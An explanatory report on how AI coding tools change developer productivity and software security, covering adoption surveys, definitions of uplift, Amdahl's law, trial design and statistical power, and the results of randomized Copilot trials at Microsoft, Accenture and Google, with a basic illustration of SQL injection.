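# Measuring how AI coding tools affect productivity and software security

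## AI coding tools and how software gets made

AI coding tools are programs that write or change computer code. They run on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and code. The first such tool to become widely used, in 2022, suggested the next few lines as a person typed. Professional developers surveyed for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reported that AI agents had written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. It is harder to find out how much additional useful software has resulted and how secure that software is. Both depend on what happens to code after it is written.

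### One change, from issue to release

Customers of an online shop might want to search their past orders. Someone on the team describes the task in an *issue* on a shared list, and the team discusses it until they agree on what to build. A developer then writes the code, perhaps a hundred lines across three files, for the search box, the database query behind it and a few automatic tests. The developer works on a *branch*, a separate copy of the project, so that the unfinished search does not disrupt anyone else's work. At sensible stopping points, the developer records a group of related edits as a *commit*, with a one-line description. Version-control software, usually Git, keeps every commit, and the team can undo any of them.

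When the search works, the developer opens a *pull request*, which is a proposed set of code changes. In the *review*, colleagues read it, ask for corrections and eventually approve it. Someone then *merges* it into the main branch of the code. Customers don't see the changes until a *release*, when the team packages merged changes into a version with its own number and a list of what is new. Teams release anywhere from a few times a year to many times a day.

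Git, and sites built around it such as the Microsoft-owned GitHub, keep a dated record of nearly all of this, which is why lines of code, commits and pull requests are such common measures of output. These units are convenient, but they vary in how much work they represent. One pull request may correct a spelling mistake, while another replaces the payment system.

### Three generations of tools

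*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts the tools into three generations by how much of this chain each can take on. The first, *autocomplete*, arrived in June 2022 with GitHub Copilot. The developer of the order search types a comment such as "find this customer's orders", Copilot suggests a query, and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. The developer does the rest of the job as before.

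*Coding agents* are AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps. From early 2025, developers could describe a task in a sentence or two and have an agent find the relevant files, edit several of them, run the tests and try again if a test failed. The developer watches, approves the edits and remains responsible for what goes into the project. Cursor and newer versions of Copilot do this inside the developer's code editor. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also work from a command line.

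Other agents carry out whole tasks on their own. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would a colleague, and the agent runs on a rented cloud machine, where it writes and tests the code, makes the commits and opens a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of agent is blurry, since Claude Code and Codex can work either way, and in practice the difference lies in the size of the task and how closely anyone watches.

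| Step | Autocomplete | Agent alongside a developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | No part | Works from a developer's prompt | Takes the issue or a written task as its assignment |
| Code | Suggests lines | Writes and edits across files, runs tests | Writes, edits and tests unsupervised |
| Commit | No part | Helps, for example by summarizing changes | Makes the commits |
| Pull request | No part | Helps to prepare it | Opens it |
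| Review and merge | People | People, with some AI help | People check the agent's proposal |
| Release | People | People | People |

The lower rows are changing. GitHub now markets Copilot for planning, review and investigating faults in running systems. *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026) gives the company's sales pitch for the change: "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." Most developers have not followed yet. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), those who develop with AI mainly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This gap matters for measurement because a tool can greatly speed up the first steps while barely affecting the last ones. Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrink between code and release.

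### How widely developers use them

JetBrains, which sells programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found much lower use in April, when it polled 1,100 people. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% a year earlier.

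A few months of growth can hardly explain all of that difference. The two companies surveyed different people, and "agent" can mean different things. Stack Overflow recruits for its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it and the respondents are not a random sample, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers to adjust for several factors, including familiarity with its own products. Its figure is probably the better guide to developers worldwide, though weighting cannot bring in people who never answer surveys.

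A minority of developers now use autocomplete alone. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 16% used only AI tools that do not act autonomously, compared with 37% in 2025, and that group includes people who just ask a chatbot. Developers still commonly write code themselves with AI help. JetBrains' respondents wrote about 38% of their code this way and 27% without AI, while agents wrote 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer ranges. Only about 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents.

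Even with heavy use of agents, most people still supervise them. In the April poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, the most common answer about trust. Only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Repositories, where projects store their code and its history online, also provide evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Agents often leave traces there, such as configuration files or commits that list them as co-authors, while autocomplete generally does not. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in almost 13,000 GitHub projects begun after August 2025 and found them in about 72%, compared with 26% of some 128,000 older projects. The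 older projects come from the group's first study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), which had estimated adoption at 22% to 29%. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so 72% may be too high for software in general, but the method also misses developers who leave no traces.

GitHub's own figures show an even steeper rise. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that agents now start 40% of pull requests on the site. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives monthly shares of 17% in March and over 40% in September, when agents started 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March count. An outside tracker, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), found signs of agent use in a lower but comparable share, 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to late September. GitHub's figures also imply that the total number of pull requests grew about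 two and a half times in six months, but this does not show that developers did two and a half times as much work.

The tools developers use change nearly as fast. JetBrains found that 18% of developers used Claude Code at work in January 2026 and 39% did by the summer, while Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year. Even a careful study of one tool can therefore be out of date before it is published.

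### What counts as an effect

Suppose the developer finishes the order search in three hours with an agent. The agent's effect is the difference between those three hours and the time the same developer would have needed for the same change on the same day without it. Statisticians call the case without the agent the *counterfactual*. If the work would have taken four and a half hours in that case, the *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or output, is 1.5. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the developer has already built the search and can't build it for the first time again, so every study needs a substitute for it.

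Last year's output is a poor baseline if the team has since doubled in size. Comparing developers who use the tool with colleagues who don't can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, suppose a firm has a hundred developers and a tool that has no effect on output. The fifty keenest developers, who each merge ten pull requests a month, adopt the tool. The other fifty, who each merge six, don't. Someone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the tool raises output by two thirds. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises when the people or tasks studied differ systematically from those left out. Developers who give an agent only the jobs it does well will likewise make it look better than it is.

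In a *randomized trial*, chance decides which fifty of the hundred developers get the tool, instead of the developers choosing for themselves. Each group then gets about half of the keen developers, half of the tired ones and half of the new hires, and differences that nobody recorded are split about evenly too. If the tool is useless, developers in both groups should merge around eight pull requests a month, and the tool will appear to have no effect. If it works, the group without it shows roughly what the other group would have done without the tool. Chance can also assign individual tasks instead of people, so that each developer does some tasks with AI and others without.

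Roughly, because an unlucky draw can still put more of the fast developers on one side. A *confidence interval* shows how much this could matter: it is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. Say that twenty developers build the order search with a tool and take 80 minutes on average, while twenty others build it without and take 100. Individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 40 minutes. The estimated saving is 20 minutes, and the 95% interval is approximately

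20 ± 2 × 40 × √(1/20 + 1/20) minutes,

or anything from 5 minutes lost to 45 minutes saved. That trial leaves open whether the tool helps. With eighty developers in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about 7 to 33 minutes saved, and a reader could be fairly confident of some benefit. The 95% describes the method: if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true effect.

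A large sample does not correct for selection bias, however. The 30,903 responses to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey allow very narrow confidence intervals, but those intervals may be centered on the wrong number if the volunteers differ from other developers.

### What a vulnerability is

The order search can arrive early, pass its tests and still be dangerous. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and the database query is an easy place to make one. When customer 4127 searches for a kettle, the shop's program sends the database this line:

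`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 4127 AND product = 'kettle'`

Suppose the program builds the line by pasting whatever the customer typed between the last two quotation marks, without checking it. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The line now ends:

`WHERE customer = 4127 AND product = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, every order in the table meets the condition, and the database returns every customer's purchases. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the query. They can prevent it by sending the query and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as something to search for. The safe and unsafe versions differ by about a line, and both pass a test that only searches for kettles. They also score the same on a measure of speed.

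Two public lists help people count such flaws. *CWE* (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of weakness, where SQL injection is CWE-89. *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register of specific vulnerabilities in released software. CVE-2023-34362 is an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, that criminals used to steal data from many organizations in 2023. The shop's flaw is clearly CWE-89, but it would probably never get a CVE number, because nobody else installs the shop's code. Even a flaw in a widely installed product gets a CVE number only after someone finds and reports it.

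Judging these tools involves three questions: how much more useful work people get done with them, how they affect the security of the software, and what either answer implies about the pace of AI research. That research consists largely of writing and running code, but it also needs computing power, which coding tools don't supply.

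## Choosing between time, output and value as the measure

Developers who start using an agent usually change what they work on. Agents help with some tasks much more than others, so developers shift toward the tasks that now take less effort and take on some they would never have tried before. There is then more than one correct figure for how much faster they work, depending on whether it covers the work they used to do or the work they do now.

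### Three measures of uplift

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, define three measures in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). *Uplift on old tasks* is the time a typical day's tasks from before AI take without AI, divided by the time they take with it. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks a person chooses once AI is available, whether or not AI helps with each one. *Value uplift* is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, when the person can choose different tasks in each case. Value can mean profit, research papers or anything else the person is trying to maximize.

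In their example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, while documents take as long as before. With the same split, the engineer now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. Value uplift requires a rule for what documents and pull requests are worth together. Suppose the rule is

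value = √(documents × pull requests),

which makes each kind of work more useful when there is more of the other. The day's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or +41%. Under this rule an even split of the day is also the best choice, both before and after AI.

The three numbers fall in the same order well beyond this example. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests in eight hours, for 33% more value. The engineer chose a different mix because it was worth at least as much, so value uplift can't be below 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done the new mix in smaller quantities, with 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, which is the new day's work divided by 1.5. The engineer preferred four of each, so the new day's work can be worth at most 1.5 times the old, which limits value uplift to 50%. Economists have applied this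 reasoning to the cost of living since Konüs in 1924, comparing shopping baskets instead of workdays.

The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) holds only if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much and people divide their time in the most valuable way. To divide their time that way, they must know how much AI speeds up each task, and developers often don't. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The engineer then finishes four documents and six pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%, but uplift on new tasks is only 25% and value uplift about 22%, so the ranking no longer holds. People who use AI on unsuitable jobs to learn how it works can cause a similar reversal.

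The measures differ more when the speedup is larger. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. A document takes one hour either way, and the value rule stays the same.

| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |

Someone could truthfully report that AI saves this second engineer 40% of the time on the old work, or that the engineer now does three days' work in one. A reader who sees only one of these claims needs to know which tasks it covers.

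### Work done only because it became cheap

Uplift on new tasks can far exceed the value gained. One of the two METR researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once its model could produce a working app from a single request. An app that would once have taken months now took minutes. But the researcher had written almost no personal software before, even with earlier AI tools, which suggests that the apps had never been worth much compared with the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill call such jobs *Cadillac tasks*, meaning jobs that people almost never did before AI made them quick but do often afterward.

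The name comes from a comparison in Cunningham's *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), a draft on the same problem. Cunningham suggests that AI has mostly made a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. A Toyota driver who switches gains something, but much less than the difference between the old prices. Cunningham also imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Counting the review as eight hours of work would make an eight-hour day look like sixteen, but hardly anyone would have spent a whole day on it without AI.

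The time the apps would have taken without AI sets only an upper limit on their value. They were presumably worth less than months of work, but one of them could still be worth a week. To narrow the estimate, Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial burden, such as a few minutes of solving CAPTCHAs, and seeing which tasks they drop. A task that someone drops over five extra minutes was not worth much more than the time it already took.

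This is a serious problem for any study that estimates how long agent-written code would have taken to write by hand. Even a perfect estimate would measure the uplift on new tasks, and the more Cadillac tasks the sample contains, the more that uplift overstates the gain in value.

### Why a large speedup in coding can be a small one overall

Uplift on old tasks has a different limit, because coding fills only part of the week. Suppose a developer works 40 hours, of which coding takes 30%, or 12 hours. If AI cuts coding time by 80%, those 12 hours become 2.4. The other 28 hours stay as they were, so the same work now takes 30.4 hours, or 76% of the week, and the overall gain is 1/0.76, or about 1.32 times. In general, if a share *s* of the time becomes *k* times faster, then

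overall gain = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

This is *Amdahl's law*, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer hardware in 1967. In the example *s* is 0.3 and *k* is 5. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 28 hours would remain and the gain could not exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43 times. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Mahmood, Bang and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to explain why tools that greatly speed up coding have had limited impact on end-to-end software development.

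Writing code may take less than 30% of a developer's time. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures productivity, puts writing new code at about 15% of the average developer's day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging. Houck and colleagues warn managers against the popular figure that AI makes coding up to 56% faster, which comes from particular coding tasks. If AI cut the time for all new code by 56%, and new code took 15% of the day, developers would work only 1.09 times as fast overall. In a 2024 survey reported in *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft developers said coding took about 11% of their week, debugging 9%, and communication and meetings 12%. These shares are rough because only 8% of those invited answered and the company was in a security push at the time.

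They also predate the wide use of agents. The gain depends on the share of work AI speeds up, and agents now help with testing, debugging and some review. If they cut the time for half the week's work by 80%, the overall speedup would be 1.67 times.

### When people can shift their effort

Amdahl's law assumes that the developer does the same work in the same proportions. How much more the developer can gain by changing the mix depends on how well extra code makes up for less of everything else. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input replaces another. It appears in the *constant-elasticity* (CES) production function, a standard formula for combining inputs into output:

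output = (a × C^r + (1 − a) × R^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ.

Here *C* is the amount of coding work done, *R* is the amount of all other work, *a* sets their relative importance, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is near zero, the inputs are *strict complements*, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is very large, they are close substitutes, and a person can use whichever takes less time. At σ = 1, the neutral case, a person who makes the best use of time keeps spending the same share of it on each input, however fast one of them becomes. The rule for documents and pull requests is an example.

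Cunningham derives the gain for someone who divides time in the best way before and after a speedup:

overall gain = (1 − s + s × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

where *s* is the share of time before AI. Applied to the same developer, with coding at 30% of the week and five times faster, the formula gives very different results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Overall gain | Share of the week spent coding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
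| Near 0 (strict complements) | 1.32 times | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 times | 16% |
| 1 (neutral) | 1.62 times | 30% |
| 2 | 2.20 times | 68% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5 times | 100% |

The top row is Amdahl's law. The last column can be used to estimate the elasticity. If coding gets faster and developers spend less of their week on it, coding and the rest of the job are probably complements. This inference holds only if the job has not changed for other reasons.

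The elasticity of substitution in software depends on which tasks are compared. Writing the order search and reviewing it are close to strict complements, since unreviewed code shouldn't reach customers however much of it there is. Two features that customers would like equally are close substitutes, because a team can build whichever one the agent handles better. Cunningham guesses that AI use mostly involves close substitutes. An estimate from repository records is about 0.25, which is much nearer to strict complements. Both can be right, because people can often choose which project to do but can't skip half the steps of the one they choose.

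The choice of elasticity (σ) can matter as much as the data on time saved. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* of January 2026 used conversations with the company's Claude models to estimate how much AI might add to annual US labor productivity growth over a decade. With the same estimated time savings, the result was 0.7–0.9 percentage points at σ = 0.5, 1.8 at σ = 1, and 2.2–2.6 at σ = 1.5.

Calculations of this kind also assume that the tasks in the data are typical. An earlier Anthropic estimate, by Tamkin and McCrory, applied the 80% time saving on tasks people brought to Claude to whole categories of work, such as writing memos. METR objects that people bring Claude the memos it can speed up most, and write more of those memos once they can use it. The saving on an average memo from before AI could be far smaller.

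The estimated gain also depends on whether the share of time spent coding was measured before or after developers began using AI. If AI makes coding five times faster and coding takes 10% of the week, Cunningham calculates a gain, with strict complements, of 8.7% if the 10% was measured before AI and 40% if it was measured afterwards. The second gain is larger because coding must have taken more than a third of the week before AI, which left more time to save. A survey of how developers spend their time today therefore can't simply replace one from 2021.

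### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers measure productivity in many different ways. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants published since 2023 and found 187 different markers of productivity or closely related outcomes. A typical study used five. Time was the most common category, but researchers recorded even the time to finish a task in different ways, using seconds, percentage changes, agree–disagree scales or interviews. The reviewers concluded that such results can usually be compared only in direction, so two studies may agree that AI saves time without giving a common figure for how much.

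Results based on developers' perceptions were also more favorable than those based on objective measures, with 71% positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14%. Some questionnaires can obscure a negative result, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have slowed down. The reviewers call their comparison exploratory, partly because many results came from the same papers, but it is a reason to check how a study measured productivity before counting it as a positive finding.

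*Lines of code* became popular because they are easy to count, and they track effort well enough for rough cost estimates. But developers score higher for padding their code and lower for solving a problem in ten lines instead of a hundred. Agents make this worse because they can produce long code with almost no human effort. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) describes an organization that went from about 4 million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected 15 million a month, roughly a 45-fold increase in the yearly rate. Nobody there could say what the additional code was worth, though one employee thought the number might still serve as an early warning.

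*Commit counts* depend on habit, since one developer may save a day's work as a single commit and another may split it into ten. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Era's Lines of Code* that commit counts also leave out code quality, review and design. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks and compared commits with a newer measure, *token spend*, the amount of text that agents process for an engineer. When an engineer's weekly token spend doubled, commits rose by only about 10%. This may be partly because JetBrains staff also used agents for research, analysis and planning, which often produce no commit. Token spend captures that activity, but it can also be high because an agent worked for hours without making progress.

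*Tasks closed*, whether issues or merged pull requests, come closer to finished work. But they vary widely in size, and counting them leaves out the work that one person's output creates for others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. It reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate of undone changes stayed flat, so quality may not have suffered, but the count of merged pull requests would have been the same if it had. Such a target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, although the added pull requests at this company were larger.

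Microsoft's preferred measure of speed tracks the time from the first planning of an idea until customers have the result. It includes waiting and review, which a count of pull requests leaves out. But a team can quickly deliver a feature that nobody wanted. Value is hard to observe, so researchers often ask workers to estimate it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times.

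Hours seem the most natural measure of speed, but they don't measure the quality of the result, and agents have made them harder to count. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents at nine o'clock and finishes all three tasks at noon. Timed separately, each task took three hours, for a total of nine. If each would have taken two hours by hand, a study that compares time per task will find that AI slowed the developer down, from six hours to nine, although the developer did six hours' work in three.

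## Running a randomized trial across developers

Researchers can avoid having to time overlapping tasks, which is hard, by assigning the tool to some developers at random and counting what everyone finishes in a day or a month, however many agents were running at once. This also lets developers change which tasks they do, as they would outside a trial. But developers differ enormously in how much they produce, so the tool's effect is hard to detect unless many of them take part.

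### A set task or ordinary work

Researchers can give all the developers the same task, such as building the order search, and time them. Within an afternoon, they know exactly what each person did and can check that the code works. This measures the speedup on one task, the *k* in Amdahl's law, but not how often developers do such a task or what they do with the time they save.

Alternatively, researchers can count the pull requests or other work that developers finish in their ordinary jobs over weeks or months. Meetings, reviews and changes in the mix of tasks then affect the result, so it is closer to value uplift, but only to the extent that pull requests reflect value.

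Longer trials give people time to learn the tool, but developers in the *control group*, who don't get the tool, are more likely to find another way to use AI or demand access. Developers also always know whether they have an AI tool, which may affect how hard they try. Doctors can avoid this problem in drug trials by giving the control group a dummy pill.

Colleagues can also affect one another's output. If developers with the tool open more pull requests, their teammates without it have more to review and less time for their own code, which makes the tool look better than it is. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals reduces this problem, but teammates tend to have similar output, so each additional teammate adds less information. If differences between teams account for a tenth of the variation in output, a trial with teams of six needs 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many developers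 as one that assigns individuals.

### How many developers are enough

A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Detecting it usually means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, in which case researchers call the result *statistically significant*. They commonly aim for 80% power, which for two equal groups takes about

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)².

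In the earlier example, the tool saved 20 minutes on the order search and individual times had a standard deviation of 40 minutes. A trial would need 16 × (40/20)² = 64 developers in each group to detect that saving. It would need four times as many to detect a saving of 10 minutes.

A trial that is too small can exaggerate a tool's effect when it finds a significant one. With twenty developers in each group, the confidence interval extended about 25 minutes either side of the estimate, so only an estimated saving above 25 minutes would be significant. If the tool really saves 10 minutes, any significant estimate from that trial would be at least two and a half times the true saving.

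Output in ordinary work varies much more than completion times on a set task. Before a trial at Microsoft, developers there completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49 (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*). With a single week of data, detecting a 10% increase would take about 4,800 developers in each group. Researchers can use fewer developers by following them for months, which evens out good and bad weeks, and by comparing each person with their own earlier output.

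### Timing everyone on the same task

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial, which ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave Copilot to 45 programmers, chosen at random. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. The program had to pass twelve automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more, up to $160. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, a reduction of 55.8% that was later often cited in marketing.

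"55.8% faster" here means 55.8% less time, so the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast as the control group. The confidence interval runs from a 21% to an 89% reduction in time, or from 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Excluding the rest can undo the balance that randomization created, because the people who didn't finish may differ between the groups. More of the control group didn't finish (30%, compared with 22% of the Copilot group). If those people were mostly slow, the trial understates Copilot's benefit.

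The task raises a larger doubt, because the server was a toy that turned one piece of text into another without using a network, and the programmers had hardly any existing code to understand. Several of the researchers also worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024, using a task closer to its engineers' real work. Google gave 96 of its engineers ten unfamiliar files of C++ code and asked them to add a service that logs messages. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and turned written instructions into edits. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114.

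This difference was significant in the researchers' direct comparison, which used the logarithm of each time to limit the influence of very slow people. But by chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and people who coded that much were about a third faster at the task. After adjusting for this, for seniority and for how often people already used AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. That estimate was not significant. Its interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial doesn't rule out that the features made no difference.

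A set task can measure learning as well as speed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 engineers, mostly junior, to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could supply complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference.

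The time saving was small partly because of how the task was designed. In the last of four pilot studies, the AI group was significantly faster, but screen recordings showed the control group struggling with ordinary Python syntax rather than with Trio. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study how people learn Trio, so they added syntax hints to the instructions. The hints suited that purpose, but they also removed some of the benefit of AI, since looking up half-remembered syntax is part of normal programming. Four of the 26 people in the control group also ran out of time on the second program, so the true gap was probably somewhat more than two minutes.

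The pilots also showed how hard it is to keep a control group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the control group used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to a recruitment service that allowed screen recording.

Participants used the assistant in different ways. Four left all the coding to it and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Participants chose their own approach, so the gap in scores may partly reflect existing differences between them.

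### Being offered a tool and using it

Cui and colleagues analyzed three trials conducted during developers' ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. All three tested Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it was mainly autocomplete. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt it. Many developers who could have used Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers chosen to get access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails five months later raised the figure to 42.5%. At Accenture, which also provided training and asked managers to encourage their staff, about 60% tried it.

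Comparing the two groups in such a trial therefore gives the effect of *offering* the tool, which is normally smaller than the effect of *using* it. Suppose access raises the share of developers who use a tool by 50 percentage points and raises average output by 5%. If the offer changed nothing for everyone else, the whole gain came from half of the developers, and their output must have risen by about 10%:

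effect per user = effect of the offer / increase in the share using the tool = 5% / 0.5 = 10%.

Comparing users directly with non-users would bring back the selection effect, since keen developers adopt first. The division avoids this because both numbers in it come from comparing randomly assigned groups. Economists call the result an *instrumental-variable* estimate.

Its main assumption is that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the tool. Accenture's training would violate this if it taught something useful to people who never opened Copilot. Small violations matter more when few people take up the offer. If an encouraging email directly raised its recipients' output by 1%, that would add 2 percentage points to the estimated effect per user if the offer raised use by 50 points. If the offer raised use by only 8 points, as in Microsoft's first two weeks, it would add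 about 12.

The method also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using the tool. Its estimate applies only to people who use the tool because of the offer, and those who ignored every email might gain less. A company deciding whether to buy licenses for all its staff should look at the effect of the offer itself, because it will also pay for licenses that go unused.

### What the workplace trials found

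Cui and colleagues report effects per user, counting anyone who had ever tried Copilot as a user, even if they soon stopped. Their main outcome was completed pull requests per week.

| Company | Developers analyzed | Who got access | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | About half, from September 2022 | +27.4% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | About 61%, from July 2023 | +17.9% | −19% to +55% |
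| Third company | 3,030 | Everyone, on random dates in fall 2023 | +54.0% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26.1% | +6% to +46% |

People usually quote the combined figure as 26%, but its *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 10.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the trials are compatible with a gain anywhere from about 6%, which would be hard to notice, to about 46%.

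The range is wider than one might expect from almost 5,000 developers because the combined figure is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates, and the third company, with 62% of the developers, gets only 6% of the weight. Its last developers got Copilot just six weeks after its first, which left little time to compare them. Microsoft gets 64% of the weight, but its informative period was also short, because few people used Copilot before the reminders in February 2023 and the control group got access that spring.

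For this reason, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks in which use differed most between the groups. Without that adjustment, the combined estimate falls to 18.7%, with an interval from −11% to +48%. The adjustment is reasonable, but the researchers registered the trials only after the trials had ended, so they hadn't publicly committed to it beforehand. They also describe an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Pull requests there fell by an estimated 39%, with a very wide margin of error. Including the Accenture trial lowers the combined gain to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

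The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. Commits rose by 14%, which was not statistically significant, while builds, which turn code into a program that can run, rose by 38%. More builds could mean more work or more trial and error. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture, which fits with more trial and error, but it barely changed at Microsoft.

At Microsoft, pull requests rose by an estimated 39% among more recent hires and 13% among longer-serving developers, and by 40% in junior positions and 7% in senior ones. Only the gains for the less experienced groups were statistically significant, and the differences between the groups were not. Those differences are significant in an analysis without the weights, but that analysis also implies that Copilot cut the output of longer-serving developers by 18%. Less experienced developers probably benefited more,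 but it is unclear how much more. Google's trial found no significant difference by seniority.

Amdahl's law can explain how a 26% gain in pull requests is compatible with freelancers working 2.3 times as fast. If Copilot made the tasks that take up 37% of the working week 2.3 times as fast and did not change the rest, total output would rise by about 26%. Copilot probably also helped less with most real code than with a toy web server.

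Microsoft researchers Butler, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Dear Diary*, combined a randomized trial with surveys and a three-week diary study to examine how using AI coding tools changed developers' attitudes. Developers came to find the tools more useful and enjoyable, but their trust in the code did not increase. Most developers (84%) reported positive changes in their daily work.

Records of the developers' activity were less conclusive. The randomized part of *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had 51 participants and found no significant differences in these records, although most of the estimated effects were medium to large. This is to be expected in such a small trial. With about 25 people in each group, it had 80% power only for differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, and the tool's effect on most measures of ordinary work is probably smaller than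 that.

### Whether others can maintain the code

In late 2024, Borg and colleagues tested how using AI to write code affects the next developer who has to change it, which the results above don't show. The study had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a recipe website, about half of them with AI. In the second phase, the other 75 each received one of these versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

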